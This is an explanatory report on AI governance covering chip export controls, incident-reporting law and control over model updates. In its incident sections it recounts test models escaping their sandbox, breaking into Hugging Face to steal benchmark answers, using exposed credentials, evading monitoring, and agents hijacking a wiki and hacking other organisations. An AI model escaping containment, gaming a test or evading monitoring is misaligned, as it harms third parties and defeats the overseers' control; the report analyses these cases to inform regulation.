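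According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule now applies to advanced AI chips whatever their destination. Not every shipment needs a licence, but Washington can require one depending on where the chip is going, who will own it and what they will use it for.

### What a licence can demand of a data centre

A country that supplies chips can attach detailed conditions to their sale. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how officials review applications to sell certain chips to China. The Federal Register text requires the buyer to screen its customers so that unauthorised parties can't use the chips remotely, and limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers.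 According to the law firm Pillsbury, samples must first be tested in a US laboratory that no Chinese-headquartered company controls.

Data centres in some other countries can apply for approval in advance under the validated end-user programme, which the bureau extended to data centres in October 2024. An operator shows once that it meets standards for physical security and cybersecurity. Exporters can then ship to it without a new licence each time, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* explains. The operator must also report to the bureau and accept inspections by US officials.

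These conditions deal with theft, smuggling and the identity of users, not with whether a model gives safe answers. The bureau could perhaps make reporting AI incidents a condition of a licence, which would be the most direct way to use chip supply for safety. But the condition would apply to the data centre's operator, which would not know that a patient had collapsed.

### The diffusion rule and its replacement

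In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. It sorted countries into tiers: close allies could buy fairly freely, arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy almost nothing, and most others faced limits on quantity. The rule also covered the weights of some closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, and approved data centres had until January 2026 to meet its basic security requirements, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025).

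The rule never took practical effect. Industry and allied governments protested, and days before the May deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which older requirements still applied, because the diffusion rule had moved some of them elsewhere in the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, describes the resulting questions about sales to Chinese-headquartered companies. The bureau's May 2026 guidance was meant to settle those questions.

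The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the main replacement for the diffusion rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally repeals the earlier rule and addresses Chinese companies that rent chips they can't buy. Since cloud services don't count as exports, it regulates the chips used to provide them. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

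Morrison Foerster put the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 can do about 1,980 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores roughly 15,800. About 760 H100s would reach the threshold, which applies to the combined chips in data centres that operate as one.

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If the Frankfurt host began renting a thousand H100s to a Chinese company next year, it would need a US licence, even if it had bought the chips for something else. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule relies on that threat because Washington can't easily send inspectors into a German data centre, but it can refuse to let the owner have more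 chips. The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion.

The French hospital's use of the same data centre would not matter under this rule, because the hospital is not Chinese.

### The bills in Congress

Congress may soon go further. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, supported a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported the next day in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) that Scott's approval was the last one needed to attach three of the bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three have a good chance of becoming law, but none had done so yet.

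The Chip Security Act deals with where chips are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a reliable way to tell whether someone has diverted exported chips. The department could choose periodic inspections, statements from companies or a signal from the chip itself. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, sensibly objects that if inspections come at predictable times, the operator can hide the evidence first.

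The AI Overwatch Act would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. It also addresses Chinese companies' remote access to chips in foreign data centres, which is the subject of the separate Remote Access Security Act. The third bill bound for the defence package, the MATCH Act, covers chipmaking machines. Under it, companies such as ASML of the Netherlands would need US permission to service restricted machines in China.

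When lawmakers moved in July to add the bills to the defence package, China called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### What a location check can prove

The most demanding form of location check uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs the number with a secret key stored on the chip, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai would need almost 90 milliseconds to answer a server in Frankfurt, nearly 9,000 kilometres away. The chip's owner could make it seem farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it seem much closer.

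The check fails if someone extracts the secret key, because another device could then respond in the chip's place. A disconnected chip can't respond, and a missing response might mean that someone has smuggled the chip or only that it is broken. The server must also be fairly close, because ordinary network delays make the estimate less precise.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. On 30 November, however, the company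 announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, to use software that can track its processors for US government audits. That makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible, at least for customers who cooperate.

Even a perfect location check would show only where the chip is, not who is using it or which model it is running. A company in Shanghai could rent a chip in Frankfurt and the chip would pass, which is why the US government wants separate rules on remote access.

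### China's questions about a kill switch

Some governments fear that chip suppliers already have far more control than this. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits on sales to China. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking in exported chips and said American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature.

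Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor, kill switch or spyware. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they never should, because hackers could find and use a kill switch too. He contrasted a kill switch with the remote-wipe feature on a phone, which the owner chooses to turn on.

Nvidia's denial that it hid a switch in its chips is probably true, because the Chinese regulator published no technical evidence with its summons and Nvidia would risk its whole foreign business by hiding one. Customers cannot easily verify the denial, though, since Nvidia writes much of the low-level software that its chips run. Even without proof, Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20, and a supplier has less leverage over customers that have stopped buying.

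### Reporting, updating and shutting down

Without a kill switch, what could Washington do through the chips about the man from Geneva?

The country that supplied the chips could learn almost nothing about the incident. Nvidia's tracking software might show that a processor was in Frankfurt and working normally, but the processor probably was working normally when the model gave the wrong answer.

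Supplying the chips also gives the US government no say over the correction. The developer's new version is a different set of weights, and it can run on the same chips without anyone's permission. But if the new version were so large that the host needed more or newer chips, refusing a licence as a safety measure could delay the correction.

Washington has some influence over shutdown, but it works slowly, because it depends on chips failing and on their need for spare parts and software updates. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory caused roughly half of the 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Restarting the job often solved the problem, but a host that could not get replacements would gradually lose capacity. A triage tool for one hospital group needs few chips compared with a training run, so the host could probably keep it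 running for years.

US law can also make it illegal to keep using a chip. The export regulations prohibit people from using or servicing an item that they know was exported illegally. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), the bureau's May 2026 guidance said that, "until further notice", it did not require data-centre operators acting in good faith to stop using or servicing their chips. The wording suggests that the bureau wanted to keep the option of requiring this later. But the violation would concern how the chips were sold, so a model that misjudges chest pain would not make a lawful shipment of chips unlawful.

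The threat to withhold future chips may be the supplier country's strongest source of influence. A German-owned host that needed more chips to expand might drop a customer if Washington asked, even though it had no American parent company that a US court could order to act. Washington has more direct ways to influence an American-owned host.

### Would locks built into the hardware change this?

Researchers have proposed chips that would give a supplier much more control. A 2024 paper from RAND, an American think tank, described "offline licensing", under which a chip would do a set amount of work and then stop until its owner entered a new code. The owner could enter the code by hand, so the chip would not need an internet connection. A government with authority over whoever issued the codes could shut down a data centre abroad by having them withheld.

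That would be real but very imprecise power over shutdown. Curl and Rozenshtein make the general point that interventions become blunter further up the stack. Withholding the code would stop every customer's work on those chips, so the hospital might lose a triage tool because another customer broke a rule. If the host had older chips without the lock, it could move the faulty model to those.

Other chip designs would come closer to controlling the model. A chip could keep a tamper-resistant record of the weights it had loaded, which would help investigators prove which version was running when the man collapsed, though they would still have to hear about the collapse from the hospital. A chip could also refuse to run any weights without an approved digital signature. Whoever controlled the signatures could block an update but not write a better one, and would need some way to judge whether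 the new version was safer.

All these designs would have to survive attacks by owners who keep the chips in their own buildings and have plenty of time. The designs would also take years to matter, because hosts would go on using the chips they already have.

Foreign buyers would have good reason to resist a lock on the chips. A lock that could stop a dangerous model could also stop a hospital's model during a trade dispute, and the United States has already used sanctions to pressure the International Criminal Court.

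## Who must report an incident, and to which country?

Most reporting duties fall on the company that developed the model or made the product built on it, although its customers usually see the harm first. Where the report goes depends on the law. Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk reports to the AI Office in Brussels, and the provider of a high-risk system reports to the country where the incident happened. California and New York require reports to go to a state office. Governments have little experience with AI incident reporting. As of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

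| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that have signed it | The same providers | AI Office | Serious incident in which the provider's model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
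| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority of the EU country where the incident happened | Serious incident with a likely link to the system | At once when the provider establishes the link, and within 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | California's Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if lives are in danger | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
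| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developer | The new office in the state's financial regulator | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. After meeting the Code's deadline for a first report, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. For a provider that has not signed, the only deadline is "without undue delay", which the Act does not define.

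Article 73 will probably have little effect before December 2027, when the first of the postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply. The European Commission published draft guidance on it in September 2025. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning for authorities among the article's purposes. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law with the same 72-hour limit as New York's, also taking effect in 2027.

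The deadlines also start at different moments. For a signatory of the Code, the period does not start until the signatory knows that its own model was involved. Under Article 73, the 15 days start when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Read literally, this could mean that a software company's 15 days start when a hospital learns of a patient's injury, even if the hospital tells the company a week later.

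### What counts as an incident?

The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several kinds of harm. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists these harms as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The firm notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

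The Act's definition of a serious incident does not list hacking. The European Commission's guidelines treat serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents for general-purpose models, and the Code sets a separate deadline for reporting them, but neither document can change that definition.

Near misses are not on the list either, so a signatory doesn't have to send the AI Office a separate incident report about each one. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that the Code does mention them. A signatory has to consider near misses when it identifies risks, and it may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model because of them. But a developer could still know of many occasions on which its model almost caused serious harm, and the AI Office might not hear about them until the model actually did.

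The American threshold is higher. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law share one definition of a critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides it into four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury that follows a loss of control over the model. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

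Arnold and Llerena object that a government would need a report to find out whether these conditions hold. It can't easily tell whether a model deceived anyone without records that the developer has not yet handed over. They would rather base the duty to report on how much an event could teach the government about risk. This broader trigger seems reasonable, since even a mandatory report would contain little more than the date and a short summary.

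### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known test of these rules began at OpenAI in San Francisco. In July 2026 the company was measuring how well its models could hack, in a test environment that was supposed to have no general internet access. The models ran without some of the safeguards used in OpenAI's public products. They found a previously unknown flaw in the software that let them install programs, and used it to reach the internet. They then worked out that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers, according to OpenAI (2026). They also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other companies' services.

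Hugging Face, which is also based in the United States, detected and stopped the intrusion. When it announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible, but it had already contacted law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). On 21 July, OpenAI announced that a combination of its own models had carried out the intrusion, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. A week later, it said that the unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for the public and that it had since deactivated the model. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August.

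Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, wrote that OpenAI said it had learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement. But in its own statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, draws on a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August. He writes that the company's monitoring missed copies of the models sharing ways to break their restrictions, and that this came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage. These accounts may be compatible, since staff could have noticed strange activity without connecting it to Hugging Face. The difference matters because the Code's five-day deadline starts when the company knows that its model was involved.

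### Did the EU learn of it from a blog?

*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reported in August that Brando Benifei, one of the members who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. But OpenAI did report the incident to the AI Office, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission privately of their incidents before going public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. This is consistent with members of Parliament learning of OpenAI's role from its website like everyone else, since a private message to the Commission does not reach them. The Commission may have first heard of the break-in from Hugging Face's blog, five days before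 OpenAI's announcement, and only later learned from OpenAI whose models were responsible.

If OpenAI first connected its models to the break-in on or after 16 July, its deadline under the Code fell between 21 and 26 July. A message sent before the 21 July announcement would have been in time. But telling an official about an incident may not count as filing the report that the Code describes, and neither OpenAI nor the Commission has published the date of the formal report. The Commission had no power to fine the company until 2 August, although the duty to report had applied for a year. It later found that the documents OpenAI had volunteered were insufficient and sent the company a request for information.

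### Did OpenAI have to report it?

Lawyers disagree about whether the incident had to be reported under the EU AI Act. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, conclude that it did, but that future incidents may not have to be. Küsters, of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, thinks it probably fell outside the Act's reporting rules. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, mentions lawyers who likewise argue that the Act's research exemption excludes testing.

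The research exemption may rule out a duty to report, because the evaluation was an internal test that involved an unreleased model. In addition, Article 55 applies only to providers of models that are on the market. Küsters sees this as a structural gap, because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts it with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as ordinary ones.

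The best answer to this is GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already released and available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a group representing small technology companies, points out. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later changes to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle, so OpenAI's case seems weak if it replies that the tested version, which had fewer safeguards, was not the version on sale.

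The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI didn't intend to test anything on Hugging Face's servers, but the models ended up there. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex (2026) that the Act can't be read as creating a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent escapes. The Commission told MLex that internal use, such as this testing, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty.

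Even if the Act covered the models, the incident had to be serious to require a report. Nobody died, and no critical infrastructure stopped working. Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not include the break-in, unless a court accepts the Commission's view that serious cybersecurity breaches count. Hugging Face could perhaps claim serious harm to its property, but it found only limited unauthorised access to internal data and no tampering with its public models.

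If the Commission's guidelines are right, OpenAI therefore probably had to report, though the argument is weaker on the seriousness of the incident than on the research exemption. As a signatory of the Code, it had also agreed to report serious breaches within five days. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so filing carried little legal risk. If only the research prototype had taken part, the duty would have depended almost entirely on whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market.

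OpenAI may have had no duty to report the incident in California, where it has its headquarters. Nobody was hurt, so only the category about deception could apply. Arnold and Llerena think that the models may have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was arguably not designed to provoke that behavior. They find it hardest to show that the incident materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. An office in Brussels had the clearest claim to a mandatory report, although OpenAI and the company its models broke into are both American.

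As the victim, Hugging Face may have had its own reporting duties. If the intruder had reached Europeans' personal data, the GDPR could have required it to notify a data-protection authority within 72 hours, where feasible. The NIS2 directive requires the organisations it covers to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. HSF Kramer stresses that these rules apply whether the attacker is a person or a machine.

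### Incidents that OpenAI may not have reported

RubyGems is an online registry where programmers download Ruby software. In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May, partly to try to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it couldn't confirm the attempt to exploit a flaw. The Commission told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

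If OpenAI's version is right, there was probably nothing serious to report. Even if the researchers are right, what happened may have been only a failed attempt, which is a near miss. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which is plausible, but the Act's wording is also narrow.

Press accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged about 18,000 posts there over two months. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as confirming a report about it. Hennis gives the same account. But Euractiv wrote ten days later that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in and not the wiki incident. Perhaps Regnier confirmed that a report existed and journalists drew different conclusions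 about which incident it covered. Euractiv's account is somewhat more convincing because it is later and distinguishes between the incidents, but the incident reports are not public.

Anthropic's case was closer to the one at Hugging Face. On 31 July, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three outside organisations (Fortune, 2026). The intrusions happened during tests, so the research exemption raises the same difficulty. The Commission official's remark that day suggests Anthropic had told the Commission beforehand, but it is not clear whether Anthropic also filed a formal report. The AI Office later found Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient too.

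Outside the EU, the developer may not know whom to tell. Fischer and Presta describe how an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI waited a month to inform the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory, Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such cases.

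In mid-September OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. That could help with the delay in Australia, but not with incidents the company fails to notice. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered what had happened at both RubyGems and the German wiki.

### Who knows enough to report?

Reporting rules work badly when one organisation sees the harm and another has the information to explain it. Usually the deployer sees the harm and the developer can best explain it, while the cloud host and chip supplier have no reason to notice anything went wrong.

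Hugging Face was in a similar position to a deployer. It could see what the intruder was doing but not who had sent it. OpenAI had records of the models' activity but didn't initially know that they explained a break-in elsewhere. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* points out that a victim may have to notify authorities, insurers and clients before it knows whether the attacker was a criminal, a state or a laboratory running a test. Its first report may therefore misidentify the attacker.

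The Code of Practice is meant to get this information to the developer. Signatories should look for incidents in outside sources, such as news reports and research, and tell customers and users how to report problems to the developer or the authorities. The Code also suggests watching public forums for patterns of use. Hennis notes that this might have revealed the agents on the German wiki. It would be much less likely to reveal a bad decision in an emergency room, because patient records are confidential and hospitals have good reasons not to discuss their mistakes publicly.

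Deployers also need information from developers. In May 2026, attackers spread malicious code through TanStack, a widely used software library, and OpenAI later disclosed that the attack had affected two of its employees' devices. In *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence*, Sharma uses the case to ask what evidence deployers should keep when a supplier has a security incident. Deployers may also not learn about faults in a model, because Article 55 requires the developer to report to the AI Office but not to warn every hospital that uses the model. A hospital that wants a warning should ask for one in its contract.

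### The man from Geneva

Suppose the man with chest pain was having a heart attack and the delay seriously damaged his heart. The AI Act covers harm that a system causes indirectly, which should include harm from a wrong ranking that a nurse followed. The harm is serious enough to count, but the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

At present, the duty to report depends largely on whether the triage tool is a medical device. If it is, the EU's medical-device regulation already requires its manufacturer to report to the French medicines and devices agency, the ANSM. The manufacturer has 15 days from when it learns of the incident, or 10 if the patient died or his health worsened seriously and unexpectedly. French law also requires the hospital to report without delay. These rules cover more incidents than the AI Act does, because they include those that *might have led* to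 death or serious harm. If a nurse had noticed the low ranking and called a doctor in time, the manufacturer could still have had to report the incident.

If the tool is not a medical device, probably nobody has to report the collapse to a national authority as an AI incident. French hospitals must report serious adverse events in patient care to their regional health agency, but the report might not mention the model if staff never suspected it.

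From December 2027, the hospital would have a clearer duty under Article 26 of the AI Act. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the system's provider first, then any importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must then report the incident to the French authority under Article 73. If the hospital is itself the provider, it would have to make that report. For a medical device, the AI Act report covers only infringements of fundamental rights, since the medical-device rules already cover harm to health.

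None of this requires the hospital to tell the American developer of the underlying model, unless the developer also made the tool. The developer has a duty to report under Article 55 if its model carries systemic risk. As a signatory of the Code, it would have to report the harm to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model was involved, or within 10 days if the man died. On the resale route, it would normally find out only if the hospital or the tool's maker chose to tell it or was required to by contract.

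The other countries in the case would probably receive no AI incident report:

- **Germany** has the servers, but the harm happened in a French waiting room.
- **Switzerland** is the patient's home, but none of the duties in the table depends on where a patient lives.
- **California** may have the developer's headquarters, but a bad ranking involves no theft of the model, loss of control or deception, and one injured patient is not a catastrophe.

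The AI Act allows EU authorities to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, so regulators in Switzerland or the United States could learn about the case that way.

The French report would be more useful if someone could compare it with others. Suppose the same model had ranked a woman in Madrid too low a month earlier. Under Article 73, her report would go to a Spanish authority and the Geneva man's to a French one. Both authorities must pass serious incidents on to the Commission immediately, so its officials might be the first to see that two hospitals with different triage tools had the same problem. They would then need to ask the developer whether its model was responsible.

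## Who decides when a model is updated or its safeguards changed?

Whoever controls the running copy of the weights usually decides when a model is updated or its safeguards changed. When a developer or cloud host runs the model, a hospital using it can delay a new version but can't refuse it for good, because the old one eventually stops working. If the hospital runs its own copy, the developer can offer a correction, but the hospital decides whether to install it.

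A model's filters and instructions can change as well as its weights. Most services put filters around a model, which are separate programs that block certain prompts and answers. The deployer writes the instructions, which tell the model what job to do. A change to the weights, filters or instructions could affect how the tool ranks a man with chest pain.

| Delivery mode | Who can change the weights | Who can change the filters | Who can change the instructions | Who can refuse a new version | How long an old version lasts |
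|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer | Developer; deployer can add its own | Deployer, within the developer's rules | Deployer, but only for a time | Until the developer retires it |
| Resale through a cloud host | Developer supplies a new version, host installs it | Host and developer; deployer can add its own | Deployer, within the host's rules | Host; deployer for a time | Usually until the host's end date |
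| Private copy under licence | Developer supplies a new version, deployer installs it | Deployer, within the licence | Deployer | Deployer | As long as the licence allows |
| Open weights | Anyone, for their own copy | Whoever runs that copy | Whoever runs that copy | Whoever runs that copy | As long as someone keeps a copy |

### How long an old version lasts

Developers don't normally change the weights of a version that customers already depend on. Microsoft says that on Foundry, its service for selling AI models, the weights stay fixed once a version leaves preview. A correction therefore usually comes as a new version, and customers can choose when to switch until the old one is retired.

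Under Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, customers get at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired. On 23 November 2026 the company announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would stop answering on 22 January, exactly 60 days later, so a hospital using it would have to test the replacement over Christmas. If the hospital had lowered the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are, to get more consistent rankings, it couldn't keep that setting, because newer Claude models reject any change to it. If the old model had misjudged a patient, the hospital couldn't rerun it after the retirement date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models, so it could in principle rerun the model for investigators.

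OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before withdrawing a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires it to act faster. Preview models may get only two weeks. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which appears to be less than the six-month minimum, and OpenAI gave no reason in the notice.

When a host resells a developer's model, the host usually sets the retirement dates. For models launched since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months in most cases and 45 days in others. After the end date, requests fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the developer. Developers can still shorten the notice. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model on Amazon Bedrock, is subject to OpenAI's own terms, including the safety exception. Databricks, a data company that also resells models, warns customers that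 a developer may set an earlier date than Databricks' own transition period would allow.

When Microsoft retires a model, it moves some customers to the replacement automatically. On 31 March 2026 it retired two versions of GPT-4o and switched customers on its standard regional service to GPT-5.1 in eight regions, including central Sweden. GPT-5.1 had not been available on that service before. Microsoft normally lets customers try a replacement on its global service about 90 days in advance, but a hospital that had to keep patient data in Sweden might not have been able to use real cases to test GPT-5.1 on the global service. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but their tool then stops working on the retirement date.

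These notice periods apply to model retirement, but a developer or host can normally adjust its filters much faster. The hospital might notice only when the tool refuses a case, perhaps because the patient's notes mention an overdose. Other safeguards can change too. AWS exempts some customers from having their prompts stored for misuse checks, but only until 31 December 2026. Governments can also press for changes. Anthropic changed some safeguards in 2026 to regain US permission to export.

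A hospital with a private copy avoids most of this and can keep a tested version for as long as its licence allows, but it has to find out about corrections and install them itself.

### What the AI Act requires when a model changes

The EU AI Act does not require a regulator to approve a new version of a general-purpose model. Because the European Commission treats a developer's later changes as part of the same model, the developer must keep the existing documentation current. For a model with systemic risk, the developer's continuing risk assessment may include more thorough checks before key decisions, presumably including the release of a corrected version.

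A company that changes the weights of another company's model can become the provider of the modified model, but only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, makes a convenient example because the company published the figures. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter in use and each token (word fragment) of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens:

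6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

A third of that is 1.1 × 10^24. Suppose the hospital group retrained V3 on a million patient records of 1,000 tokens each, or 10^9 tokens in all:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^9 ≈ 2.2 × 10^20 operations

That is about one five-thousandth of the threshold, so the hospital group would not become the model's provider.

Many developers keep secret how much computing they used to train their models. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the figure for the original model, the Commission substitutes a third of one of its general thresholds, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. If a developer used 5 × 10^26 operations and didn't disclose it, the true threshold would be a third of that, or about 1.7 × 10^26, which is about fifty times the substitute. A company that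 modified the model could then become a provider, with all the duties for systemic risk, partly because the original developer kept its figure secret.

It may also be unclear who modified the model. When a customer retrains a model through the developer's service, the developer still holds the weights, and the Commission thinks control of the weights may be an important factor.

The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the threshold. More seriously, computing power is a poor measure of how much a change affects safety. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1, a DeepSeek model based on V3, to answer questions the original avoided because of Chinese censorship. It used about 40,000 prompts. Even at 5,000 tokens each, the retraining would have used about one 25,000th of the computing power needed to reach the threshold. Similar retraining can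 remove a model's refusal to help with dangerous tasks. The Commission could still call such a change significant, since the one-third test is only indicative, but it tells companies in its FAQ that they become providers by modifying a model only in "exceptional circumstances".

### When a change makes the triage tool a new system

The Act will be stricter about changes to high-risk systems, such as the triage tool, once its rules for those systems begin to apply in December 2027. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment, and that either affects compliance or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

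A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. Under Article 25, if another company made the change, that company becomes the provider, and the original provider normally has to give it information and technical help.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a vendor that replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment tool with a newer version, which significantly changes the tool's accuracy. The need for a new assessment may depend on whether the original one allowed for such a swap, so providers have a reason to define the first assessment broadly. Schnurr also lists new filter settings and revised instructions among the changes that could affect compliance.

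New instructions alone can make a company the provider of a high-risk system. A company that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider, even if it never touches the weights, because it has changed the system's purpose. The same would be true of a hospital that set one up to rank emergency patients. The chatbot's maker does not have to help the new provider under Article 25(2) if it clearly ruled out such uses. But Schnurr finds it unclear whether Article 25(4), which requires component suppliers to cooperate, would still apply.

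Rules that assess one system at a time can miss an update's effect on other systems. In Schnurr's hospital example, one tool scores patients' risk before surgery, and another vendor's tool uses the score to decide how closely to watch them afterwards. The first vendor then makes a planned update that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The update is probably not a substantial modification, but it slightly changes what the scores mean. The second tool may then miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has changed it.

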